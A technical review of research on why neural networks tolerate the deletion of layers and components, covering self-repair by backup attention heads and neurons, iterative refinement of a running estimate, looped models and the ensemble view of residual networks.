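McGrath and colleagues ran an intact 32-layer language model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks for the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they recorded the output of every attention part and MLP part at the last token, then calculated each output's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction.

They then applied resample ablation to one attention component and recomputed all the direct effects, averaging over the replacement prompts. The ablation can't affect earlier components, and any change in later ones is a response to it.

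In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating an attention part with a large direct effect, such as the one in layer 18, made the attention part in layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The other later attention parts hardly changed. Many late MLP parts lower the logit of the top token in the intact model, which they call erasure, and these parts lowered it less after the ablation.

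Across all prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated part was in the middle layers. The response was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from MLP parts reducing their erasure, rather than from one attention part taking over from another. Attention parts made up more of the response when the ablation was in earlier layers.

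Wang and colleagues had earlier seen backup behaviour in the attention heads of GPT-2 small and suggested that dropout caused it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would encourage the network to develop substitutes for them. But the Chinchilla model shows repair even though its training used no dropout and never skipped layers, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

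Their measurements cover only the logit of a single token. Restoring that logit does not restore the rest of the output distribution, or any features that the ablated part would have supplied to later layers.

### Repair of single attention heads

Factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, and replacing a whole attention part is a large change. An attention part adds up the outputs of several heads, each with its own pattern of attention. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced one head at a time on ordinary text from the Pile. They measured repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, repair is 0.3.

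Rushing and Nanda found repair for many late-layer heads in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, including on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. There was almost none on some tokens, while on others the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. They doubt that one simple mechanism could explain all of this.

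Some of the repair needed no later component at all. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so nothing comes after a head in the last layer except the final normalisation. Ablating such a head still lowered the logit by less than its direct effect. If the normalisation divides by $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta a_{\text{head}}$$

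The output of a head that supports the prediction usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$, and the normalisation scales up everything that remains. If the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the new logit is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

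Rushing and Nanda estimate that, averaged across many layers, normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication because they counted only the top 2% of tokens and limited the share restored on each token to between 0 and 100%. Without these steps, a few extreme values dominated the average. The figure could also mean that normalisation restored more than the head had contributed in about 30% of cases.

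Normalisation is more likely to compensate in this way after zero ablation, and therefore after layer deletion, than after resample ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, which the researchers chose because it showed the effect well, the norm of the residual stream fell on 91% of the selected tokens after resample ablation and on all of them after zero ablation. But normalisation multiplies every logit by the same factor. This can restore some of the model's confidence, but it can't change which token ranks first, so it can't explain why top-1 agreement stays high after a deletion.

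Two later papers found that normalisation accounted for little of the repair they measured. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributed at most 4.5% of the response to it. That study mostly replaced a neuron's activation with its value on an opposite statement, which need not reduce the residual stream's norm, so the result doesn't contradict the estimate for ablated heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fixed the normalisation at its original values during ablation, and the backup heads it studied kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

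### Neurons that stop suppressing

Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP response to individual neurons and described an effect they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Deleting the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although no component has taken over the head's function.

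A few neurons often did much of the repair. When a head in Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, although that layer has 11,008 neurons. Which neurons responded depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Many other neurons also made small changes, which partly cancelled each other, so the strongest few are only part of the response.

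### Repair in larger models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured how repair changes with model size in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The task was indirect object identification, a standard test in this field. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name.

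Researchers ablated heads that retrieve the correct name and sorted the model's response into three parts. Copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name the model already favours, may lower it less. All the other heads and the MLPs may contribute more, and the final normalisation may change. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs.

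To test whether later heads caused the repair, Gupta and colleagues fixed the main responding heads and the copy-suppression heads at their original outputs so they couldn't adjust. The table gives the results in logits. A negative fall means the margin rose after the damage.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in margin | Fall when the heads can't adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
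| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, repair made up for the whole loss, and preventing the heads from adjusting eliminated nearly all of that repair. In the largest model, repair made up for only about a third of the loss. One reason is that the larger models have less copy suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, copy suppression removed the equivalent of 25% of the margin, compared with 5% at 12B.

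The responding heads still mattered at 12B. Holding only the backup heads at their original outputs caused a further loss of 0.30 logits, although attention heads as a whole had added only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that in larger models the response may involve more heads, some of which work against each other, but they did not test this.

If the same trend holds for whole layers, repair explains less of the robustness of large models than of small ones. The evidence is thin because it comes from one task with templated sentences. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, so the task and the ablated component probably matter in addition to size.

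### Standby copies and responses to error

Repair could be evidence for either redundancy or iterative refinement. The compensating component may be a backup that can do the deleted component's job but normally does little of it, or it may be correcting a larger error than usual.

To distinguish the explanations, we would need to know whether the later component does the same job as the deleted one or only performs its usual computation on a different input. Showing that it responds to the residual stream isn't enough. A deletion affects later components at the same token position only through the stream, so a standby copy would have to respond to it too.

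McGrath and colleagues give a toy model that distinguishes a component that substitutes for a deleted one from a component that merely stops suppressing it. The output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$. In the suppressing case, $f = -x$, so $y$ is always zero and removing $x$ changes nothing. In the substituting case, $f$ is zero while $x$ is intact and equals $u$ when $x$ is missing, so $y$ is always $u$. Removing $f$ as well as $x$ distinguishes the two cases, because the output stays at zero in the first but drops from $u$ to zero in the second.

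Gong and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small, using the task of identifying the indirect object. Three name-mover heads normally copy the correct name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of ablating each alone. This is the pattern expected from duplication, and the experiments that deleted several whole layers showed little sign of it.

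The backups also responded specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more important they became after an ablation. The known backups ranked far above other heads when the name movers were missing, but not when the researchers ablated other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve further cases, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12.

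Rushing and Nanda interpret the same backup heads as evidence for iterative inference, their name for the refinement account. They suggest that an early component writes a signal that a name is needed, the first head able to supply the name does so, and later heads then don't act on the signal. The backups also move names on ordinary text, and they began to do so on this task when the researchers gave them the stream that the name movers normally receive. In this account the backups can do the same job as the name movers and also respond when that job hasn't been done, so the two explanations overlap. However, Rushing and Nanda note that later layers don't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, and that some circuits may be too complex for several layers to repeat.

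The shape of the response could help to separate the explanations. A standby that switches on only after a failure should do nothing until the loss is large enough, whereas a component that corrects an error should respond in proportion to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal in those neurons by a dose $\lambda$, from $+1$ (intact) through 0 (neutral between true and false) to $-1$ (the value for the opposite statement), and measured how much each later component supported the correct answer:

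$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those, so they gave more support as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu conclude that apparent repair is a counterweight already active in the intact model, not a backup that switches on. However, they selected components whose outputs relate to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

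A linear response rules out a threshold, but the component could still be doing the same job as the neurons upstream. For example, a component with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.4$ contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1.0 when the signal is neutral, so it helps throughout despite its negative slope. The backup heads in GPT-2 small may be like this. Gong and colleagues call them dormant, but the heads already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, and their contribution grew as more name movers were ablated.

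Backup heads may not respond directly to a missing answer. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected backup heads, leaving it in place for every other component, and the backups' response almost disappeared. In that experiment, at least, the backups seem to have responded to changes that the full ablation caused in other components.

Nearly all of this work concerns heads, neurons or attention parts. For whole layers, the most direct evidence comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who scaled one layer's update up or down in the input to the next layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The next layer usually opposes the update, and this opposition grew almost linearly as the update was scaled up and weakened as it was scaled down. When they removed the update entirely, which for the next layer is the same as deleting the previous one, some layers wrote in the same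 direction as the missing update. A layer that had only stopped opposing the update should produce output roughly unrelated to it, so these layers seem to have supplied some of what was missing. The effect was strongest in earlier layers. They measured only direction, so the result doesn't show how much of the update was restored, and they caution that removing an update puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. A smooth change from opposing an update to supplying part of it looks more like error correction than a spare copy becoming active.

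## Iterative refinement: layers that correct a running estimate

The idea that layers correct a running estimate comes from image classification and predates research on repair in language models. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, wanted to explain why residual networks tolerate the loss of a layer. If each layer turned its input features into a new and more abstract set, as researchers commonly assumed, deleting one should do as much harm as it does in a plain network.

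### Estimating the same features

Residual image networks consist of a few stages. The layers in a stage have outputs of the same size, and a projection changes the size between stages. Greff and colleagues propose that the layers in a stage all estimate the same features. The first layer makes a rough estimate, the others improve it, and new features appear only in the next stage.

Let $a_i^k$ be the value of feature $i$ after layer $k$ of a stage, and let $A_i$ be the value the feature is converging to on the same image. The layers estimate the same feature if

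$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_i^k - A_i\right] = 0$$

where the average runs over images. An estimate can be wrong on any one image, but it can't be systematically too high or too low. Subtracting the condition for layer $k-1$ from the condition for layer $k$ gives $\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - a_i^{k-1}] = 0$. In a residual network this difference is the layer's update, so every update must average zero across images.

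Greff and colleagues checked the condition on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. In the first three of its four stages, the average error stayed close to zero, and its standard deviation fell from layer to layer. In the last stage, the estimates were systematically too low. They also reproduce an example of one filter in three successive layers. After the first layer, the nine image patches that activated the filter most showed six shiny highlights and three light sources. After the third, eight of the nine showed highlights.

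On this account, deleting a layer makes the next layer's input less accurate but doesn't change what that input represents, so the next layer can still do mostly the same work. Reordering the layers within a stage also does limited harm, because they all read and write the same features. Greff and colleagues exclude the first layer, which has no estimate to improve, and they accept that a network could come to depend on a particular order.

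The condition is weak, though, because an update can average zero over all images and still replace a feature with an unrelated one on every image, as long as both features have the same average. Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which standardises each feature across a batch of examples and so helps to keep the average update near zero. The falling standard deviation isn't decisive either. $A_i$ is unknown, and if the stage's last output is used in its place, the distance to that output shrinks even when the layers' updates are independent. If each update has variance $v$, the variance of the remaining difference after $k$ of $K$ layers is $(K-k)v$, which falls steadily to zero.

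Greff and colleagues also derive a more demanding form of refinement, for highway networks. These resemble residual networks but have learned gates that control how much of its input each layer keeps. Suppose a layer receives an old estimate $a^{k-1}$ and computes a new one, $H$. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_H^2$, the most accurate way to average them is

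$$a^k = a^{k-1} + T\,(H - a^{k-1}), \qquad T = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_H^2}$$

If the old estimate has four times the variance of the new one, then $T = 0.8$ and the new estimate gets most of the weight. The update is larger when the two estimates are further apart. A residual layer can learn an update like this, but its architecture doesn't require it.

### Updates that reduce the loss

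Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, define refinement in terms of the loss. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss when the final classifier reads the stream $h$ directly and skips any remaining layers. If an update is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_l + f_l(h_l)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + f_l(h_l)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}$$

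with an error that shrinks with the square of the update's size. The left side is the loss after layer $l$, so applying the expansion to each layer in turn gives the loss of the whole network:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_0) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h_l)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_l)}{\partial h_l}$$

Training lowers the left side, which it can do by making the inner products on the right negative. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so an update with a negative inner product moves the stream towards a lower loss. Each layer then resembles a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the stream for one input instead of the network's weights. But training only constrains the sum, so a layer's own term can be positive if later layers use its output to lower the loss.

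Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient in four residual networks that classify small images. The cosine was negative on average in every layer and more negative in higher layers, reaching about −0.1 in the last layer of a 110-layer network. When they attached the classifier after each layer of the final stage, accuracy rose gradually. The last five layers mainly corrected predictions on borderline images, where a change in probability of less than 10% would flip the answer, but they also raised the loss on images that the network already classified correctly.

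The early layers behaved differently in the two networks that had no learned projections between stages. The first layer's update had a norm up to twice that of its input, and deleting one of the first few layers was catastrophic. Higher layers made much smaller changes, and for most of them, deletion had minimal effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the early layers build a representation and the later ones refine it. In the two networks with projections, no single deletion did such severe damage, which suggests that the projections built much of the representation.

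If the later layers all made the same kind of correction, one layer, applied repeatedly, could replace many. To test this, Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last layer of the trained 110-layer network 20 extra times. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the layer's output. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of roughly five images out of only about 51. The loss on the test set got worse.

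Sharing weights during training also failed at first. When each stage used one set of weights from its fifth layer onwards, the activations again exploded. The network did worse on new images than an ordinary 38-layer network with a similar number of parameters. Giving each repetition its own batch normalisation solved most of the problem:

| Network | Parameters | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
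|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, separate weights | about 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared weights, separate normalisation | about 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 110 layers, separate weights | about 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

The extra repetitions helped slightly on the easier data set and not at all on the harder one, while separate weights helped on both. The later layers therefore don't all compute the same function. Refinement doesn't strictly require identical layers, because different layers could correct different parts of the same estimate.

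Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on a transformer, Pythia 6.9B. In every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, though its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. Random vectors of the same size (about 8.4 million entries) have a cosine below −0.0006 only 5% of the time, and nearly all the measured values were lower than that. This comparison could make the values look more unusual than they are, because real updates and gradients may be concentrated in a few directions, but chance would not produce such a consistent sign.

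Even so, a cosine of −0.05 means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. A low value is partly unavoidable because the gradient depends on the actual next token, which is not part of the model's input. Much of the update may also prepare features for later layers, which this measure doesn't count as progress.

### Early guesses that later layers replace

If a transformer keeps a running estimate, lens predictions should approach the final prediction gradually, and they generally do. Belrose and colleagues also found that a tuned lens trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest rise in perplexity. Neighbouring layers therefore represent their predictions in similar ways, which is necessary for one layer to correct another's estimate.

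We can't use the tuned lens to test whether the model's estimates are unbiased in Greff and colleagues' sense. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens's average prediction differs from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. The tuned lens has much less bias, but its learned offset can remove a constant difference that is present in the residual stream.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to measure how often early predictions remain unchanged through the final layer. They ran four models with up to 8 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens in over 75% of cases, compared with 33% at the output. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the final layer. When the first layer's top prediction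 was a token outside the 1,000 most frequent, it changed nearly every time.

They call this pattern "guess-then-refine". The first layers have gathered little context, so the safest guess is a common token such as "the".

The lens itself could have produced the pattern, because its training text also contains many common tokens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues trained another lens in which the most frequent token influenced training 1,000 times less often, but that token still dominated the early predictions. They also found that, at each layer, the lens gave frequent tokens about the same probability as the final output did. The two results are compatible. If "the" has a probability of 6% at every position and no other token has more, it is the top prediction everywhere, even though 6% may be correct on average.

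The layer at which a prediction settles depends on the token. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so nearer layer 20. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, the first token emerged around layer 27 in Pythia, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This suggests that easier predictions need fewer layers, but common words have an advantage because they are often the default guess.

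Another of their experiments doesn't use the lens. While Pythia was classifying the sentiment of a sentence, they copied the stream at the position where it gives its answer, then inserted the copy at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". Later layers can evidently replace an early estimate that doesn't suit the task, but only if enough of them remain.

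### Why a falling loss is not enough

The evidence from lenses and gradients also fits a sum of independent contributions. Suppose a model is choosing between "the" and "sofa", and the stream starts with a logit difference of 2 in favour of "the". Five layers each add 0.6 in favour of "sofa", whatever the stream contains. If "sofa" is correct, the loss after each layer is as follows:

| Layers applied | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
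|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "sofa" minus logit of "the" | −2.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Loss | 2.13 | 1.62 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

A lens would show a common word as the early guess, replaced by a more suitable word at the fourth layer. Every update has a negative inner product with the gradient. But no layer corrects another, and after a deletion the remaining layers would add exactly what they added before. The difference would fall from 1.0 to 0.4, and "sofa" would still be the predicted word.

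The Taylor argument has the same limitation, because it applies to any small update that lowers the loss, whether or not the layer used the existing estimate to compute that update.

Refinement needs a stronger condition: a layer's update must depend on the error that earlier layers have left. In the simplest case, there is a target $h^*$ and each layer removes a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the remaining distance to it:

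$$f_l(h_l) = \eta\,(h^* - h_l)$$

With $\eta = 0.3$ and ten layers, $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, of the initial error remains. The first layer's update removes 30%. Yet if we delete that layer, only 4.0% remains, because every later layer receives a larger error and makes a larger correction. If the later updates had stayed the same, 32.8% would remain.

Real models have no known target, but deletion provides a test that doesn't need one. As before, let $\bar h_l$ be the stream after a deletion and $h_l$ the stream in the intact model. If later layers correct the error, their updates should change in the direction opposite to the displacement:

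$$(\bar h_l - h_l)\cdot\left[f_l(\bar h_l) - f_l(h_l)\right] < 0$$

If the layers contribute independently, this product should be close to zero. Lens readings and gradient cosines from the intact model can't establish its sign, because that requires changing the input and measuring the response, as repair experiments do. A layer could pass this test by shrinking everything in the stream, useful or not, so to count as refinement, its response should also bring the prediction back towards the original.

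Updates of the highway form subtract part of the existing value, so they pass the test as long as the new estimate $H$ doesn't change with the old one. An ordinary transformer layer has to learn to subtract in this way.

### Models that reuse their layers

Some models apply the same layers repeatedly. Each layer has the same weights on every pass, so its update can change between passes only because its input, the residual stream, has changed.

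Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, tested this design on tables. Their models receive rows with known labels and predict the labels of further rows without updating their weights. They trained a small transformer with six layers, another with one layer, and a third that runs its single layer up to six times. The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer model, with about 20% of the parameters and the same amount of computation. The one-layer model without looping did clearly worse.

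This result shows that one function, applied repeatedly, is enough for the task, but the six-layer model may not have learned to apply the same function six times. The experiment was also small, and all three models did worse than the best current model of this kind.

Balef and colleagues also deleted layers from six larger tabular models and measured the effect with a separate decoder at each depth. When they deleted a middle or late layer, performance dropped just after it and then recovered in later layers, which they interpret as self-repair. But the recovery alone doesn't establish repair, because in the example of "the" and "sofa", predictions would also improve after a deletion as the remaining layers added their usual contributions.

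Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model with 3.5 billion parameters around a loop. Two opening layers, $P$, turn the text $x$ into a representation $e$. Four core layers, $R$, update a state $s$ that starts as random noise, and two closing layers, $C$, convert the final state into the next-token probabilities $p$:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

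With $r = 32$ passes, the text goes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers, although the model has only eight distinct ones. The number of passes varied at random during training, so the model learned to produce an answer after few or many. More passes improved its results, and the gains continued through more passes on mathematics problems than on simpler science questions.

The loop receives $e$ again on every pass. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which must use the data at each step to find the right solution. They gave the opening and closing layers separate weights because earlier studies of ordinary transformers had found that the first and last layers differ from the interchangeable ones in the middle.

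If the loop refines an estimate, the state should eventually stop changing. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested this in four looped models on school mathematics problems, using the state after 128 passes as the reference. The state settled quickly in three of them, including Geiping and colleagues' model and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to run in a loop, but kept drifting in the fourth, Ouro. *Solve the Loop* (2026) bases a new design on this convergence, in which the model makes an initial estimate and then refines it until it almost stops changing.

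Each layer in the loop settled at its own fixed point. Once that happens, a complete pass returns the stream to where it started, so the rest of the loop must undo whatever any one layer changes. The layers also kept different roles. A layer's attention patterns were more like its own on other passes than like those of other layers, and in the converted models the loop repeated the middle stages of the original model. A model can therefore refine an estimate repeatedly even when its layers do different jobs.

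The convergence owes something to the architecture, which limits what it can tell us about ordinary transformers. Blayney and colleagues write one pass of the loop as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(x_t, e)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ stands for the nonlinear part. A disturbance $\delta$ in the state becomes $A\delta$ after one pass, plus any change in $\mathcal{R}$. In the converted Llama, the largest eigenvalue of $A$ has a magnitude of 0.48, so the linear part by itself eventually reduces a disturbance by about half on each pass. In an ordinary residual stream, $A$ is the identity matrix, and the linear part preserves the disturbance in full. Only the layers' updates can correct it.

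### Layers that have no estimate to refine

The refinement explanation can't apply to the first layer, which has no earlier estimate to correct. This fits the severe damage from deleting that layer, which Balef and colleagues also saw in most of their tabular models. The two tabular models that best tolerated the loss of early layers both process the table extensively before it reaches the layers that Balef and colleagues deleted, so the first of those layers already receives something like an estimate. This suggests that deleting a layer is most harmful when that layer builds the first usable representation, whatever its position in the model.

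Iterative refinement also doesn't explain layers that compute new features. A layer that writes a feature no earlier layer has estimated isn't refining an existing estimate. If that layer is deleted, later layers can restore the feature only if they can compute it themselves. In the image networks, Greff and colleagues could place the changes to new features at the projections between stages. A transformer's residual stream has the same width throughout, so the architecture doesn't mark where one set of features replaces another.

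Layers also need to replace some features rather than refine them. Greff and colleagues compared several kinds of layer in a small language model that builds its word vectors from characters. Residual layers gave a perplexity of 91.3, hardly better than the 92.6 of a plain layer, while highway layers gave 79.1. They attribute the difference to the highway layers' gates, which can remove parts of the input depending on what else the layer detects.

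Stored knowledge is another limit. Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, trained 12-layer language models with about 200 million parameters, in which each layer could learn to repeat itself. They measured performance on mathematics in bits per byte, which reflects how well a model predicts the text (lower is better), and performance on common-sense questions by accuracy.

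| Model | Mathematics, bits per byte | Common-sense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 2.16 | 47.7% |
| 12 layers, up to three passes each | 1.69 | 50.1% |
| 36 layers, run once | 1.80 | 52.3% |

Repeating 12 layers worked better on mathematics than having 36 separate ones, but the 36-layer model did best on common-sense questions, where allowing up to seven passes instead of three brought no further gain. Frey and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge that separate weights can store and repetition can't supply. The models are small, and predicting mathematical text is not the same as solving problems. Later layers also learned to repeat more often than early ones, although training did not directly reward this. This is consistent with Jastrzębski and colleagues' finding that refinement happens mostly in later layers.

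## Ensembling: layers whose independent contributions are summed

Repair and refinement both require later layers to respond to what earlier layers wrote. The ensembling explanation doesn't require this, because the output depends on a sum of many contributions and no single one determines it. The idea comes from Veit and colleagues, whose work on image classifiers treats a residual network as a collection of shallower networks.

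### Counting paths

In a network with three layers, the final stream is $h_3 = h_2 + f_2(h_2)$. Writing out $h_2$ and $h_1$ in the same way gives

$$h_3 = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1\big(h_0 + f_0(h_0)\big) + f_2\Big(h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1\big(h_0 + f_0(h_0)\big)\Big)$$

The input $h_0$ appears eight times, and each appearance marks one path from input to output. At every layer, a path goes either through the layer's function or around it, so a network with $n$ layers has $2^n$ paths. If we delete the middle layer, $f_1$ becomes zero and the expression shrinks to

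$$h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_2\big(h_0 + f_0(h_0)\big)$$

Now $h_0$ appears only four times. Deleting any one layer removes every path through it, which is half of the total.

Paths also differ in length. One of the eight paths skips all three layers, three go through one layer, three go through two, and one goes through all three. In a deep network, most paths go through about half the layers.

### Deleting and reordering modules

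Veit and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They count each convolution as a layer, so their network has 110 layers but 54 residual modules, each with two convolutions. A module corresponds to one layer of a transformer. For comparison, they trained a plain 15-layer VGG-type network with the same number of channels throughout so that they could remove any layer.

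The plain network failed after any deletion, but deleting a module from the residual network had a noticeable effect only if that module reduced the image's resolution, and even then the effect was modest. A 200-layer network with 66 modules gave similar results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

The researchers then deleted several modules at random. Error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, much as an ordinary ensemble gradually worsens as it loses members. With ten modules missing, the error was around 20%, compared with 6.1% for the full network, though Veit and colleagues describe this as a slight drop in performance. With 20 modules missing, performance dropped severely.

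Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, a share of $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. The paper mistakenly gives this share as roughly $10^{-6}$, which would take about 20 deletions.

Swapping random pairs of modules also raised the error smoothly, which Veit and colleagues count as further ensemble-like behaviour. But the order would make no difference if each module's contribution did not depend on its input, so the rise in error suggests that the modules depend on one another to some extent.

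### The importance of short paths

Veit and colleagues argue that a network can lose 99.9% of its paths and still classify about 80% of images correctly because only short paths matter. They ran images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient back through $k$ randomly chosen modules and around all the others. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with $k$.

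They multiplied this size by the number of paths of each length to estimate where the gradient comes from. Almost all of it came from paths through 5 to 17 modules (10 to 34 convolutional layers). These paths make up only 0.45% of the total, since more than 95% go through 19 to 35 modules.

Short paths are also more likely to survive a deletion. After $d$ of $n$ modules are gone, the share of paths of length $x$ that remains is

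$$\binom{n-d}{x}\Big/\binom{n}{x}$$

For the network with 54 modules, this gives:

| Modules on the path | Paths left after 1 deletion | Paths left after 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% |

After 20 deletions, 9% of the 5-module paths remain and only 0.005% of the 17-module ones, which fits the severe drop in performance.

The gradient estimate is rough because it adds gradient sizes as if all the gradients pointed the same way. If gradients from different paths point in unrelated directions, the size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of paths. The greater number of long paths then makes much less difference, and the paths that contribute most of the gradient would be even shorter than estimated.

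To check that short paths are enough for training, Veit and colleagues retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active on each batch of images. The error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% of ordinary training. Long paths evidently don't need to carry gradient during training, though they could still affect the trained network's output.

### Why paths are not separate predictors

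The path count describes a true sum of $2^n$ terms only if every layer is linear. If each $f_l$ is multiplication by a matrix $F_l$, then

$$h_3 = (I + F_2)(I + F_1)(I + F_0)\,h_0$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives eight separate terms. A nonlinear layer acts on the sum of everything that reaches it, and we can't divide its output among the paths. For example, suppose a layer computes $\max(0, x - 1)$ and two paths each deliver 0.6. Either one alone would produce an output of zero, but together they produce 0.2, which belongs to neither path. What we can always write as a sum is the embedding plus $n$ updates, and each update may depend on the ones before it.

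Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive an expansion that handles nonlinear layers. They multiply each layer's function $F_i$ by a small factor $\lambda$. Numbering the layers from 1 to $n$ and writing $z$ for the input to the first, the output of the stack is

$$z + \lambda\sum_{i} F_i(z) + \lambda^2\sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)\,F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3)$$

They present this as a proof of the ensemble view. The first sum fits that view, because every layer acts directly on the input and the results are added. But the second sum contains each layer's effect on the updates of later layers, so it measures dependence between layers.

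The expansion also gives the effect of deleting layer $s$. To second order, the output changes by

$$-\lambda F_s(z) - \lambda^2\sum_{i<s} F_s'(z)\,F_i(z) - \lambda^2\sum_{j>s} F_j'(z)\,F_s(z)$$

The first two terms are the missing update, and the last is the response of the later layers. Ensembling requires that response to be small, but small updates don't guarantee that it is. With $\lambda = 1/n$, the missing update is of order $1/n$. The response has up to $n-1$ terms of order $1/n^2$, so it can be just as large. It is smaller only if later layers are insensitive to their input or their responses largely cancel.

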